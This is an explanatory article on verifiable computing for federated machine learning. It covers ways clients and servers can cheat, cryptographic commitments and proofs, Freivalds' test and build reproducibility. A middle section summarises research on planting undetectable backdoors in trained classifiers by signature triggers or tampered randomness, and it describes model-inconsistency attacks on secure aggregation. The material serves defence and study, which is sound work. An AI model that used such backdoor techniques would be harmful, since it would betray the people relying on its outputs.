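# Verifiable computing for distributed machine learning

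## How federated training works and how a member could cheat

Federated learning is a way for several parties to train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its data to itself. A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, and training means adjusting the weights until the formula fits a set of examples. Ordinary training gathers all the examples in one place, whereas in federated learning each party, or client, adjusts the weights on its own examples and sends only the result to a server, the aggregator, which combines what it receives. McMahan, Moore and colleagues named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with mobile phones in mind. Google has since used it in its Gboard phone keyboard, and hospitals, insurers and drug companies have taken an interest because they hold data that they cannot or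 will not hand over.

Because each client keeps its data local, participants cannot watch one another work. A client that receives a model from the server has to trust that the other clients trained as agreed and that the server combined their results correctly. Verifiable computing is a family of techniques, some cryptographic and some built into hardware, that let the party that ran a computation give others evidence that it ran the right one.

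How much one cheating member matters depends on the size of the federation. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, distinguish federations of devices, which can have billions of members that each probably take part once, from federations of organisations, which typically have 2 to 100 members, most of which take part in every round. A single dishonest member may be insignificant among millions of phones but matters much more among three hospitals.

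### One round of federated averaging

The standard training method is federated averaging, from the 2016 paper. Before training starts, the parties agree on a specification consisting of the model, its starting weights, the training rule and the rule for combining results. A round then goes as follows.

1. The server chooses the clients for this round, all of them in a small federation or a random sample in a large one.
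2. It sends each chosen client the current global weights.
3. Each client trains on its own data. It takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient (how the error changes as each weight changes) and moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error. In symbols, w ← w − η∇ℓ(w; b), where ℓ is the error, b the batch and η the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. A client with n_k examples that makes E passes over them in batches of B takes E·n_k/B such steps.
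4. Each client sends back its update, meaning either its new weights or their difference from the old ones.
5. The server averages the updates, counting each client in proportion to its number of examples: w_new = Σ (n_k/n) w_k, where n is the total. The result is the next global model.

Members take many training steps on their own machines to save communication. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds this way than with the usual method of one step per round. The method relies on everyone receiving the same model. In their experiment with two digit-recognising networks, averaging gave a bad result when the networks had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, the average did better on the full training set than either network alone.

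### Three hospitals

Suppose hospitals A, B and C want to fit the formula y = wx, with a single weight w. Each has one data point (x, y): A has (1, 3), B has (2, 4) and C has (1, 2). They measure error as (wx − y)²/2, so the gradient is (wx − y)x. Each hospital starts from w = 1.0 and takes one step with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Hospital | Data (x, y) | Gradient at w = 1.0 | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
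| A | (1, 3) | (1 − 3)·1 = −2 | 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.2 |
| B | (2, 4) | (2 − 4)·2 = −4 | 1.0 + 0.4 = 1.4 |
| C | (1, 2) | (1 − 2)·1 = −1 | 1.0 + 0.1 = 1.1 |

Each hospital has one example, so all three count equally, and the new global weight is 3.7/3 = 1.233. Starting from that weight, the second round gives 1.41, 1.54 and 1.31, which average 1.42. With more rounds, the weight settles at 13/6, about 2.167, which is the weight that best fits all three points together.

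### Ways to deviate unseen

Almost any departure from this procedure still produces a plausible number. The table shows what the first round would give instead of 1.233.

| Deviation | New global weight |
|---|---|
| C skips the work and returns 1.0 unchanged | 1.200 |
| C trains on (1, 5) instead of (1, 2), and so sends 1.4 | 1.333 |
| C trains on nothing and sends an invented 2.0 | 1.533 |
| C trains honestly but reports eight examples instead of one | 1.140 |
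| The server drops B's update | 1.150 |
| The server counts B for half and A and C for a quarter each | 1.275 |
| The server replaces C's 1.1 with 0.5 | 1.033 |
| The server sends 1.233 to A and B but 1.0 to C | two different models |

In the dropped-update case, hospital B sent 1.4 and gets back 1.15. If it assumes an honest average of three, it calculates that A and C sent a total of 2.05. They really sent 2.3, but B has no way to know that because 2.05 is also a reasonable total. In the second row, C's 1.4 is exactly what B sent after honest training, so no one can tell from the number alone that C cheated.

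Clients have ordinary reasons to cheat. Nakamura (2026), in *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns*, describes organisations that stop training when budgets or priorities change but continue to collect the shared model. The members have contracts, but these provide no technical check that the training took place. A free-rider can add the last change in the global model to the current global model, which takes little computation and is rather effective. In round two, C would compute 1.233 + 0.233 = 1.467 without using its data, and the result would fall between the honest results of A and B. Because a client can also lie about how many examples it has, Nakamura uses a plain average that ignores the reported counts.

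Statistical detection of such clients has improved. Nakamura tested an older detector on a standard set of handwritten digits, with 30% of the clients starting to free-ride in round three. Against the trick just described, it had an F1 score of about 0.2, where 1 means every free-rider is caught and no honest client is flagged. Nakamura's own detector averaged at least 0.90 in 39 of 40 main settings. However, it needs an honest server and a majority of honest clients. It looks for imitations of earlier global models and for clients that stand out from the rest, and it relies partly on a training record that the client supplies and could forge. Its results are useful grounds for suspicion, but they fall short of showing that a given hospital did a given computation.

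Some deviations are accidental. *ExclaveFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) mentions bugs and misconfigured preprocessing as well as deliberate deviations, such as training for fewer rounds, using only part of the promised data or skipping a step that filters out certain records.

*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos et al., 2026) assumes that the aggregating server may omit, reweight or replace what clients send. The threat model of *PRoVeFL* (2026), a protocol that splits the server's job among two or more machines, adds that a server may send incorrect global models back.

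Sending different models to different members can expose their individual updates as well as spoil the training. Many federations use secure aggregation, in which members add random masks to their updates. The masks cancel out in the sum, so the server learns only the total. With three members, a server can get round this by sending two of them models chosen so that their trained weights cancel when added. The total is then the third member's weights, unmasked. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2021) concludes that secure aggregation, as then used in federated learning, gave members no additional security against a malicious server.

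### Four tools for fixing a record

Cryptography has standard tools for making sure that nobody can later change what they sent or received.

A *hash* is a short fingerprint, often 256 bits, that anyone can compute from a file of any size. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, so A, B and C can compare hashes to check whether the server sent them different models. *Flamingo* (2023), a secure aggregation protocol, builds in this check. Each client mixes the hash of its model into the seed that generates its masks, so the masks cancel only if everyone has the same model.

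A *digital signature* ties a message to its sender. The sender signs with a secret key and publishes a second key that anyone can use to check the signature. Without the secret key, it is infeasible to sign a new message, even after seeing many signed ones, so a server cannot pass off an invented update as hospital B's.

A *commitment* fixes a value without revealing it. It mixes in a secret random number, because if hospital A published a plain hash of a patient record, anyone could hash every likely record and look for a match. In the common Pedersen scheme, the commitment to a value m is c = m·G + o·H, where o is the random number and G and H are public elements of a mathematical group. The commitment is hiding, because c reveals nothing about m, and binding, because the committer cannot later show that c commits to a different value.

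A *Merkle tree* does the same job for a large collection. The owner hashes every record, then hashes the hashes in pairs, repeating until only one hash, the root, is left, and publishes it. To show that one record belongs to a collection of a million, the owner supplies the record and about 20 hashes along its path to the root. Adding random numbers to the records before hashing keeps anyone from guessing the other records from these hashes.

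With these tools the hospitals can build a record of who sent what and when, but that record would still include the 2.0 that C invented, with C's valid signature.

### Why testing the finished model does not settle the matter

Testing the finished model would be almost useless for detecting free-riding. If C returned the weights unchanged in every round, the global weight would settle at 2.2, the best fit to A's and B's points, instead of the 2.167 that honest training gives. A weight of 2.2 would pass any reasonable test, and C would own a model to which it contributed nothing.

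Tests are also weak against a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on chosen inputs. Avent and colleagues describe an image classifier that labels green cars as birds but performs normally otherwise, so its overall accuracy hardly changes. They cite experiments in which attackers who controlled 10% of the participating devices planted a backdoor even though the server ran anomaly detectors.

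*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some settings no practical test can detect a backdoor. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The firm delivers a model that passes every accuracy check, then sells applicants a small change to their application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, that guarantees approval. Formally, a backdoor consists of two procedures. The first trains a classifier and outputs it with a secret key. The second uses the key to change any input slightly so that the classifier gives it the opposite label. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the classifier from an honestly trained one.

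The first of two main results assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Most of cryptography depends on this assumption. If it holds, a model trained by any procedure can be given a backdoor that is undetectable to a tester who can only feed the model inputs and look at its outputs. The backdoored classifier treats part of each input as a message and part as its signature, and flips its answer if the signature is valid. A tester cannot find an input that triggers the backdoor without forging a signature.

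The second result covers testers who see everything, including the weights and training data. Like much of post-quantum cryptography, it assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. It applies to a narrower class of models, which have one hidden layer of random weights that training never changes. The dishonest trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Verifying the training is therefore not enough by itself. The verifier must also supply the randomness, get proof that the trainer drew it properly, or have several servers, at least one of them honest, generate it jointly.

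The 2022 full-access constructions only cover networks with one hidden layer. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out that an outsider without the key to the lattice-based construction can efficiently find stronger adversarial inputs than the backdoor provides. Their own backdoor works in deep networks and is undetectable, up to a small error, even to testers with unlimited computing power. It requires that the first layer be a fixed random matrix that compresses its input, that the later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and that the inputs be whole numbers in a bounded range. It is also a different kind of backdoor, which makes very different inputs produce almost the same output.

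These theorems concern a single trainer who controls the randomness. In a federation, a server that draws the starting weights is closer to that position than hospital C, which controls one update in three. The theorems rule out treating a clean test as a general guarantee, though they don't imply that any given federated model hides a backdoor. For this reason, *SoK*, a 2026 review of verifiable federated learning by Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues, argues for evidence about the training process itself.

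### Verifiability among the other guarantees

Writing about federations often conflates several kinds of protection. *Distributed Machine Learning and the Semblance of Trust* (Usynin, Ziller and colleagues, 2021) defines five of them separately. Privacy is control over how much anyone can learn about an individual from the data, while secrecy means that only the owner sees the data. Security means that an adversary cannot threaten the system as a whole. Accountability is the ability to trace a result to its source, and verifiability is the ability to guarantee that the inputs are processed honestly and that the computation has integrity.

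If the three hospitals encrypt their updates, they gain secrecy, but C can still encrypt an invented 2.0 instead of a real 1.1. If they sign their updates, they gain accountability because they know the 2.0 came from C, but they still don't know whether C trained.

In 2021 Usynin and colleagues reported that no published system for distributed learning supported what they call output verification, a guarantee that the result is correct and the processing honest. They saw a conflict with privacy, since checking the training could mean inspecting the data. They proposed verifiable computing, in which the party that ran the computation shows the others that a specific, pre-agreed algorithm produced the result, with its software dependencies matching "to the very bit". This could be done with protected hardware that reports which code it is running, or with cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing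 about the data. They also warned that data quality is much harder to verify than correct processing. Faithful training on poisoned records would pass the check.

The report that the field was empty was slightly overstated, because VerifyNet, published in 2020, already let clients check the server's sum. Rizzini and colleagues note, however, that outsiders cannot run that check and that it does not cover the clients' training. The review examines 13 systems published from 2021 to 2025, seven based on cryptography and six on hardware. Ten address the server's combining step and six address the clients' training, but only two tie the training to a dataset that the client fixed beforehand.

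## Prover, verifier and the claim being checked

Two systems can both be called "verifiable federated learning" even though one proves that a server added numbers correctly and the other proves that a hospital trained on a particular set of records. Comparing them requires knowing exactly what each one proves, who produces the evidence and who can check it.

In verifiable computing, a *prover* runs a computation and provides the result with evidence, and a *verifier* examines the evidence and accepts or rejects it. The public claim being checked is the *statement*. Information the prover knows but the verifier does not see, such as patient records, is the *private input*, which cryptographers call the witness.

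### From interactive proofs to outsourced work

The theory grew out of interactive proofs, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced in 1985. The prover tells the verifier an answer, and then the two exchange messages in which the verifier asks questions the prover cannot predict. Thaler, in *A Crash Course on Fast Interactive Proofs*, requires that an honest prover be able to convince the verifier and that the verifier catch a lying prover with high probability, even if the lying prover has unlimited computing power.

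Other researchers applied the idea to computation in general, under names such as "checking computations" and "delegating computations". In *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, Kairouz and colleagues trace this work back to Babai and colleagues. In *Non-Interactive Verifiable Computing* (Gennaro, Gentry and Parno, 2009), a client with a weak computer sends a function F and inputs x₁, …, x_k to a worker. The worker returns each y_i = F(x_i) with a proof, and checking the proof must take much less effort than computing F. In their protocol, the checking time depends on the length of the output, not on how long F takes to compute. But the client must first do a one-time preparation, which according to Parno's summary takes work proportional to the size of F written as a circuit, so the client saves time only if it uses the same F on many inputs.

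Unlike the weak client, which knows the inputs but lacks the time to compute, the server in a federation may have plenty of computing power but lacks the data, so it could not redo hospital A's training however much time it had.

### Statement, private input and relation

A *relation* R is a fixed procedure that takes a statement s and a private input p and returns 1 if they fit together and 0 if they do not. The statement is true if R(s, p) = 1 for some p. *PoCoFL* (George, Mishra and Abidin, 2026) expresses every rule a federation might want to enforce in this form.

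In round one, hospital A moved the weight from 1.0 to 1.2 using its data point (1, 3). Suppose A has published a commitment c_A to that point, made with the random number o. The statement is (1.0, 1.2, c_A), and the private input is the point (1, 3) and o. The relation checks that (1, 3) and o produce c_A, and that 1.0 − 0.1·(1.0·1 − 3)·1 = 1.2.

The commitment matters because without it, the claim would only be that one training step on *some* data point leads from 1.0 to 1.2, and the same could be said of almost any number in place of 1.2. For example, one correctly computed step on the point (1, 11) leads from 1.0 to 2.0, the value Hospital C invented.

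Evidence for a statement can have several properties, and a given system may have some and lack others.

*Completeness* means that if R(s, p) = 1 and both sides follow the rules, the verifier always, or almost always, accepts. A hospital that did the work therefore has little or no risk of being rejected by chance.

*Soundness* means that if the statement is false, the verifier accepts with only a tiny, stated probability, whatever the prover does. Thaler's definition covers provers with unlimited computing power. Cryptographers call a system an *argument* if it is sound only against provers with realistic computing power. Most of the short proofs in verifiable machine learning are arguments.

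Federations need *knowledge soundness*, a stronger property, because a Pedersen commitment hides its content perfectly. For any commitment c and any value m, some random number o exists that makes c a commitment to m. So some o opens hospital C's commitment to (1, 11), and the statement "2.0 follows from the point inside C's commitment" is true, even though C committed to (1, 2) and nobody can find that o. Plain soundness only rules out proofs of false statements, so it doesn't rule out a proof of this one. Knowledge soundness requires the prover to *know* a fitting p. Formally, an efficient procedure called the extractor can recover p from any prover who succeeds often enough, for instance by rerunning the prover with different questions. Because the commitment is binding, C cannot know two ways to open it. George and colleagues rely on knowledge soundness and binding to conclude that a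 rule holds for the data inside the commitment.

*Zero knowledge* means that the evidence reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement. Formally, there must be a simulator, an efficient procedure that knows s but not p and produces conversations that the verifier cannot tell from real ones. The verifier could run the simulator itself, so it learns nothing more from a real conversation.

Zero knowledge hides p but not s. Anyone who reads A's statement can compute the gradient, −2, and conclude that A's point satisfies (x − y)x = −2. Both (1, 3) and (2, 3) satisfy this equation, so it doesn't reveal the point, but it does rule out many others. Hiding the update requires another tool, such as secure aggregation.

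*Succinctness* means that the evidence is short and quick to check. Kairouz and colleagues mention proofs of a few hundred bytes that take milliseconds to verify, whatever the size of the computation. *Publicly Verifiable Non-Interactive Arguments for Delegating Computation* (Paneth and Rothblum, 2014) describes a verifier whose running time is almost proportional to the input's length and grows only with a power of the logarithm of the amount of computation. The verifier still has to read the statement, which is long when it lists every client's update.

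Checking a succinct proof can take longer than doing a small computation directly. George and colleagues had clients prove that their model reached an agreed error on committed data. For four small images, a client needed about 80 seconds to make the proof, and a verifier needed 0.9 seconds to check it. Computing the error on those images directly would take far less than 0.9 seconds, so the proof saves the server no time, but it lets the server check the result on images it cannot see.

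### Freivalds' test

A verifier can use a test by Freivalds to check a matrix product without recomputing it. Matrix multiplication takes up most of the time in training a neural network.

Let K be the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and L the matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). A careless prover returns M, with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51), so one entry is off by one. To check M without multiplying K by L, the verifier picks a random vector v from the four possible vectors of zeros and ones, and compares K(Lv) with Mv.

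| v | Lv | K(Lv) | Mv | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | accepts a wrong product |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | accepts a wrong product |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | rejects |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | rejects |

In the worst case, the verifier catches the error half the time, whatever the size of the matrices. To see why, let D = KL − M be the matrix of errors, and suppose that its entry in row i and column j is not zero. Entry i of Dv is that number times v_j, plus a sum that depends only on the rest of v. Whatever the rest of v is, switching v_j from 0 to 1 changes the total, so at most one of the two choices makes it zero. The chance of missing the error is therefore at most 1/2, and *On Nondeterministic Derandomization of Freivalds' Algorithm* gives the same bound. With 20 independent random vectors, the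 chance falls below one in a million. If the verifier works with whole numbers modulo a large prime q and draws the entries of v from all q values, a single test misses the error with probability at most 1/q.

The test takes 3n² multiplications for n by n matrices, while recomputing the product with the schoolbook method takes n³. For 2 by 2 matrices the test takes more multiplications, 12 against 8, but for n = 1,000 it takes 3 million against a billion.

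The test is complete, and it is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power, as long as the verifier draws v after the prover has fixed M. A prover who knew that v would be (1, 0) could put anything in the second column of M. The test is not zero knowledge, because the verifier sees all of K, L and M, and in a hospital those matrices contain patient data. It also requires exact equality, but real training uses rounded numbers, so K(Lv) and Mv may differ in the last digits even when the prover is honest.

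### Clients and server as provers in turn

While the clients in a federation train, each one is a prover, and the other participants want to know that its update is genuine. Once the server has combined the updates, it becomes the prover and the clients become the verifiers. Kairouz and colleagues give the examples of a client that might prove its values lie in a certain range, and a server that might prove it summed the updates, shuffled them or added the noise that privacy requires.

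A client that acts as verifier may not have seen all the inputs to the claim. For example, the statement "1.233 is the average of the three updates" depends on updates from A and C, which B has never seen. If the server supplies them, it can choose their values, and B checks only that the server averaged them correctly. B needs a source for A's and C's submissions that the server cannot rewrite, such as commitments that A and C have signed.

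Definitions of verifiable federated learning have changed over time. For Kairouz and colleagues, it means that one party can prove to another that it faithfully executed the desired behaviour on its data, while keeping that data secret. Zhang and Yu (2022), in *Towards Verifiable Federated Learning*, extended this to federations without a central server and defined verifiability as one party's ability to prove to others that it performed its task "without deviation". They dropped the secrecy condition, and their survey covers reputation scores and contracts that reward good data. Korneev and Ramon (2024), in *SoK: Verifiable Cross-Silo FL*, define it from the verifier's side, calling a federation verifiable if selected parties can check that *all* participants performed their tasks correctly.

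Korneev and Ramon leave out systems that check only identity, ownership or the origin of data. They also leave out systems that look for statistical outliers, because an unusual value may still be valid. By that standard, Nakamura's free-rider detector is not verification. Most of the protocols they survey meet only part of their definition. They list 17 protocols that check the aggregation and four that check the clients' own computations, and only one protocol is on both lists.

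The two groups also tend to make different assumptions about who might cheat. According to Zhang and Yu, research on verifying the server commonly assumes that clients upload their results truthfully, while research on verifying clients commonly assumes that the server follows the rules. A federation that installs one system of each kind is therefore not automatically safe from both dishonest clients and a dishonest server. If only the server can check C's evidence, A and B still rely on the server.

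### Who can check the evidence

Rizzini and colleagues attach to every verifiable system a verifier class, meaning the set of parties able to check its evidence.

| Who can check | What the check is good for | What others must still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The server | Refusing a bad update before it enters the average | That the server really ran the check and reported the result truthfully |
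| The other members | Deciding whether to go on with the new model | Outsiders have to believe the members |
| An appointed auditor | Settling a dispute from the record afterwards | Everyone else has to believe the auditor |
| Anyone | All of the above, by any party and as often as it likes | Nobody's word, only the assumptions behind the evidence |

Evidence that only a few parties can check is weaker, mainly because it is of little use in a dispute. If A accuses C and only the server can check C's evidence, a court or regulator has to rely on the server's opinion. The problem is worse when checking requires a secret key. Outsiders cannot run VerifyNet's check, for example, because it needs secret values that a trusted authority gives the clients during setup. In many schemes with a secret checking key, the key holder could also forge evidence that passes, so its word that the evidence passed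 proves little.

Interactive proofs have a similar weakness. A recorded conversation can convince only the verifier who asked the questions, since the prover and the verifier could have agreed on them beforehand. If the proof is zero-knowledge, a simulator can even produce convincing conversations without any private input. The usual remedy is the Fiat–Shamir method, in which the prover computes the questions by hashing its earlier messages. The proof becomes a single file that anyone can check later. George and colleagues use proofs of this kind so that an internal auditor or a supervisory authority can repeat every check from the recorded messages, without access to the hospitals' data.

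An outsider can check the signature on evidence from attested hardware, but only by trusting the manufacturer's keys and certificate services, which may change over the years. Rizzini and colleagues argue that such evidence convinces only designated verifiers.

When anyone can check a proof, anyone can also read the statement it proves. A federation that wants public proofs but private updates therefore has to put commitments or encrypted updates in the statement instead of the plain numbers.

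### Seven claims

Rizzini and colleagues assess which of seven claims a federation supports, and for whom, whereas earlier definitions classify a federation only as verifiable or not. The claims refer to a transcript, an append-only record that starts with the specification and the initial model. For each round, it lists a round identifier, the submissions, the clients admitted, the aggregate and the final model. Rizzini and colleagues call freshness "uniqueness" and the last claim "non-equivocation".

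| Claim | Prover | Content | A breach among the three hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data binding | Client | The submission refers to the dataset the client fixed earlier | C registers (1, 2) and swaps in (1, 5) |
| Correct local training | Client | The update follows from the previous global model by the agreed rule, on data that match the registered commitment | C invents 2.0 |
| Admissible update | Client | The update meets the entry conditions, such as a size limit | C sends 500 |
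| Freshness | Client | The evidence belongs to this round of this run | C resubmits its round-one update with its old evidence |
| Correct admission | Server | The server admitted exactly the submissions that passed the checks | The server drops B's valid update |
| Correct aggregation | Server | The new model follows from the admitted updates by the agreed rule | The server counts B for half |
| One story told to all | Server | Every member receives the same result | The server sends 1.233 to A and B but 1.0 to C |

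The claim about admission depends on who writes the record. In PoCoFL, the server proves that it used every update in the recorded set exactly once, but George and colleagues state that this doesn't prove that every submission entered the set. A server that never recorded B's 1.4 could still give a valid proof that 1.15 is the average of A's and C's updates. Rizzini and colleagues have each client append its own submission to the transcript, which would make B's 1.4 visible to everyone.

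### Hospital A's statement and the replay problem

In round two, hospital A starts from 1.233 and arrives at 1.41. Its full statement and private input are:

- s = (Spec, t = 2, w₁ = 1.233, A, c_A, u = 1.41)
- p = ((x, y) = (1, 3), o)

Here Spec is the specification, including an identifier for this particular run, t is the round, w₁ is the global model after round one, c_A is A's commitment and u is the update. The relation R(s, p) equals 1 if two conditions hold:

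- c_A is the commitment to (x, y) with random number o
- u = w₁ − 0.1·(w₁x − y)·x

The claim includes the round number and the previous model to stop a client from reusing old evidence. If the federation left both out, each client would prove only that u follows from *some* earlier model by the agreed rule on its committed data. Suppose C trains honestly in round one and sends 1.1 with valid evidence, then sends the same 1.1 and the same evidence in round two. The statement is still true, so the verifier accepts it, and the new average is 1.35 instead of 1.42. C can do this in every later round without training again.

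Leaving only the previous model out of the claim does more damage. C could then start from any value, say 10, and apply the agreed rule correctly to its own data point. The result would be 10 − 0.1·(10 − 2) = 9.2, and the claim that 9.2 follows from some model by the agreed rule would be true. The global weight would jump to 4.05.

If the statement named the model but not the round or the run, a client could reuse old evidence whenever the server used the same model again, as happens when it repeats a failed round or starts a new run from the same weights. If the statement omitted the client's identity and commitment, one client could copy another's submission.

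These defences work only if the verifier takes the context from the record rather than from the client. George and colleagues have the server do this before it checks a proof. It discards a second message from the same client, and any message whose client, round, rule, model or parameters differ from the expected ones. This adds almost no overhead.

Zhang and Yu describe another defence against reused updates, from the TrustFL system. Its clients must train on a different selection of their data in each round, chosen by a fixed rule, so that honest updates from different rounds differ.

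### Which claims imply which

Correct local training is the only claim about how the update was produced, and it still needs data binding. Without a dataset registered beforehand, C could choose to send 2.0, work out that training on (1, 11) produces that update, commit to that point and train on it correctly. If both claims are proven, the update must come from the data that C registered. Those data may still not be real, since C could have registered (1, 11) at the outset.

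An update can be admissible without coming from correct training. Suppose the hospitals agree that no update may move the weight by more than 0.3. C can invent a new weight of 1.3 and prove that it is within the limit without using its data. B trains honestly, but its update moves the weight by 0.4 and fails the check. Correct training therefore doesn't guarantee admissibility unless the training rule in the specification includes shrinking large updates to fit the limit.

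George and colleagues propose an entry condition under which a client proves that its new model has a low enough error on its committed data. The proof does not cover how the client trained the model. C's invented 2.0 has an error of zero on C's own point (1, 2), while the 1.1 from honest training has an error of 0.405. C's invented model would therefore pass any threshold, including those too strict for the honestly trained one.

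Such rules can still be useful. George and colleagues simulated 100 clients learning to recognise handwritten digits over 100 rounds. In two of the rounds, a fifth of the clients sent a model that always answers 0. The shared model reached 49.4% accuracy when the server accepted only updates that met the error condition, and 33.1% when it accepted every update. The simulation applied the rule directly without generating proofs, so it did not test the cryptography.

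A freshness requirement can be added to any other claim but cannot replace one. If the only other requirement is a size limit, C can send the same 1.1 in every round without doing any new work, and produce new evidence each time that 1.1 is within the limit.

A server can aggregate correctly and still produce a bad result if it admits a bad update. If C's 2.0 is admitted, for example, the server can truthfully prove that the average is 1.533. Checking only the clients' evidence is also insufficient, because the server can combine good updates wrongly. The server's proof establishes correct admission as well as correct aggregation only if it re-runs the check on every client's evidence. In PoCoFL it does not, so a verifier first checks each recorded client proof and then the server's proof.

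A valid proof of aggregation does not guarantee that every participant receives the same result. A server could send A the correct average of A's and B's values, 1.3, and send C the correct average of A's and C's values, 1.15, each with a valid proof. Nobody would notice until A and C compared results or looked them up in a shared log.

### Accuracy, accountability and privacy

An accuracy test measures how well the model performs, while verification checks whether the agreed process produced it. Honest training on poor data can produce a bad model that passes verification, and C's invented 2.0 is closer to the best joint weight of 2.167 than any honest first-round update. A prover can also prove the accuracy itself, which is still verifiable computing, but the proof then covers the test and not the training.

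Signatures give the hospitals accountability but don't show who did the training, so accountability and verification are most useful together. Korneev and Ramon assume that members of a federation of organisations care about their reputations and cheat only where nobody can detect it. If they are right, signed evidence that anyone can check might prevent a lot of cheating without any update being rejected. Reputation deters only deliberate deviation, though, so the assumption is less useful when a hospital's software has a bug.

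Privacy and verification depend on each other. Zero-knowledge proofs let a verifier check an update without seeing the data, but the update itself may still leak information about the data. Privacy measures in turn depend on the server behaving honestly, as shown by the attack in which it sends different models to different members.

Noise particularly complicates the connection. In many federations, clients add random noise to their updates for differential privacy, so that nobody can tell whether a given record was used. If each client draws its own noise, C can train honestly to 1.1, claim 0.9 as noise and still send 2.0. Rizzini and colleagues discuss the available remedies, which make the noise part of the statement being proved. The client either commits to a random seed before the computation starts or uses a verifiable random function, which lets an auditor confirm that the client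 drew the noise properly.

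## What it means for two computations to match to the bit

To check hospital A's round-two claim, a verifier has to decide whether the update u equals w₁ − 0.1·(w₁x − y)·x. On paper that question has a clear answer. On a computer it often doesn't, because computers round almost every result and two honest machines can round differently. A federation therefore has to settle what it means by "the same computation", which could be any of these:

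- *The same ingredients.* Both runs used the same code, libraries, starting weights, data, order of examples and random seeds. Members can compare hashes of all these before training starts.
- *The same output bits.* Both runs produced identical results, down to the last binary digit. Members can compare one hash of the output.
- *The same mathematical rule.* Both results follow from the agreed formula, give or take rounding.

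Any one of these can hold without the others. When C trained on (1, 5) instead of (1, 2), it sent the same 1.4 as B, so the bits matched even though the data differed. Usynin and colleagues call for dependencies that match to the very bit, but identical dependencies don't guarantee identical results.

### Pinning the ingredients

Weights and data are files, so a hash can identify them directly. Software is harder to specify because a training program relies on many libraries, which rely on others in turn. The usual solution is a container image, a snapshot of a filesystem that holds the program, its libraries and its settings. An image is a stack of layers, each identified by a hash of its contents, so a single hash can identify the whole image. If the specification includes that hash, each hospital can download the image from anywhere and confirm that it has the same files as the others.

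Developers build images from a recipe called a Dockerfile, but the same Dockerfile can produce different images. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026), in *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, reran 5,298 builds that had succeeded in 2023. Less than two years later, 72% still succeeded, but none produced an image with the original hash. Of the 1,096 rebuilt images whose contents they could compare with the originals, only 70 had exactly the same package versions.

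Building the same recipe twice can produce different bits, even minutes apart. Solarin (2026), in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, built recipes from 1,123 GitHub projects twice each on the same platform, and only 2.7% gave the same hash both times. Fixing the timestamps made another 18.6% match. The remaining 78.7% still differed, largely because of leftover logs, caches and unpinned versions. Solarin's worked example repairs a recipe by naming the base image by its hash, pinning the library version and setting the build's clock to an agreed date. *MHub.ai* (2026), which describes a platform for medical-imaging models, notes that pinning a library works only if that library pins everything it depends on, which a model's developer often cannot control.

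It is safer for the hospitals to agree on the finished image and keep a copy. They then need a way to check that it was built from the source code they reviewed. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) calls a build reproducible when the same source, dependencies, tools, instructions and environment give bit-for-bit identical output on separate machines. Anyone can then rebuild the image and compare hashes without trusting the original builder. Pinning the build environment, as the package manager Nix does, isn't enough on its own, because a compiler can still insert the current time or write files in a varying order.

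A matching hash shows only that two files are the same. Arko and Asad state that evidence about a build's origin doesn't show that the source is safe, that the dependencies are free of backdoors or that the compiler is correct. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, found a logic bug in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed-source matrix library for its graphics processors (GPUs), which do most training. Hospitals that all pinned a faulty library could get identical wrong results. A published hash also doesn't show that C ran the image, though protected hardware can provide some evidence of this by measuring the code it loads.

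The computation also depends on software outside the container image. A container shares the host machine's operating-system kernel and usually its GPU driver. Yang and colleagues point out that the driver sometimes translates a program into machine code when the program loads, so a driver update can change the results of an unchanged program. The specification should therefore name the driver as well.

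The order of examples needs the same care, since ordinary data loaders produce different batches when the number of GPUs changes. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on a single numbered sequence of text windows that depends only on the seed and the list of data files. With R GPUs, GPU r takes the windows whose numbers leave remainder r when divided by R. Adding GPUs changes which GPU processes a window but not which windows make up a training step.

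### Why the same ingredients can give different bits

Computers usually store real numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant binary digits and an exponent. Double precision keeps 53 binary digits, about 16 decimal ones. The number 0.1 has no finite binary form, so the computer stores the nearest value it can, and it rounds again after each addition. As a result, the grouping of a sum matters:

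(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

Floating-point addition is not associative, so when the server averages the three hospitals' first-round weights in double precision, the result can depend on the order in which it adds them.

| Order of addition | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|
| (1.2 + 1.4) + 1.1 | 3.6999999999999997 | 1.2333333333333332 |
| 1.2 + (1.4 + 1.1) | 3.7 | 1.2333333333333334 |

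No patient would notice the difference. But changing one bit of a hash's input changes about half of the output bits. A verifier who compares only hashes can therefore tell that two results differ, but not whether the cause was a difference in the sixteenth decimal place or C making up the value 2.0.

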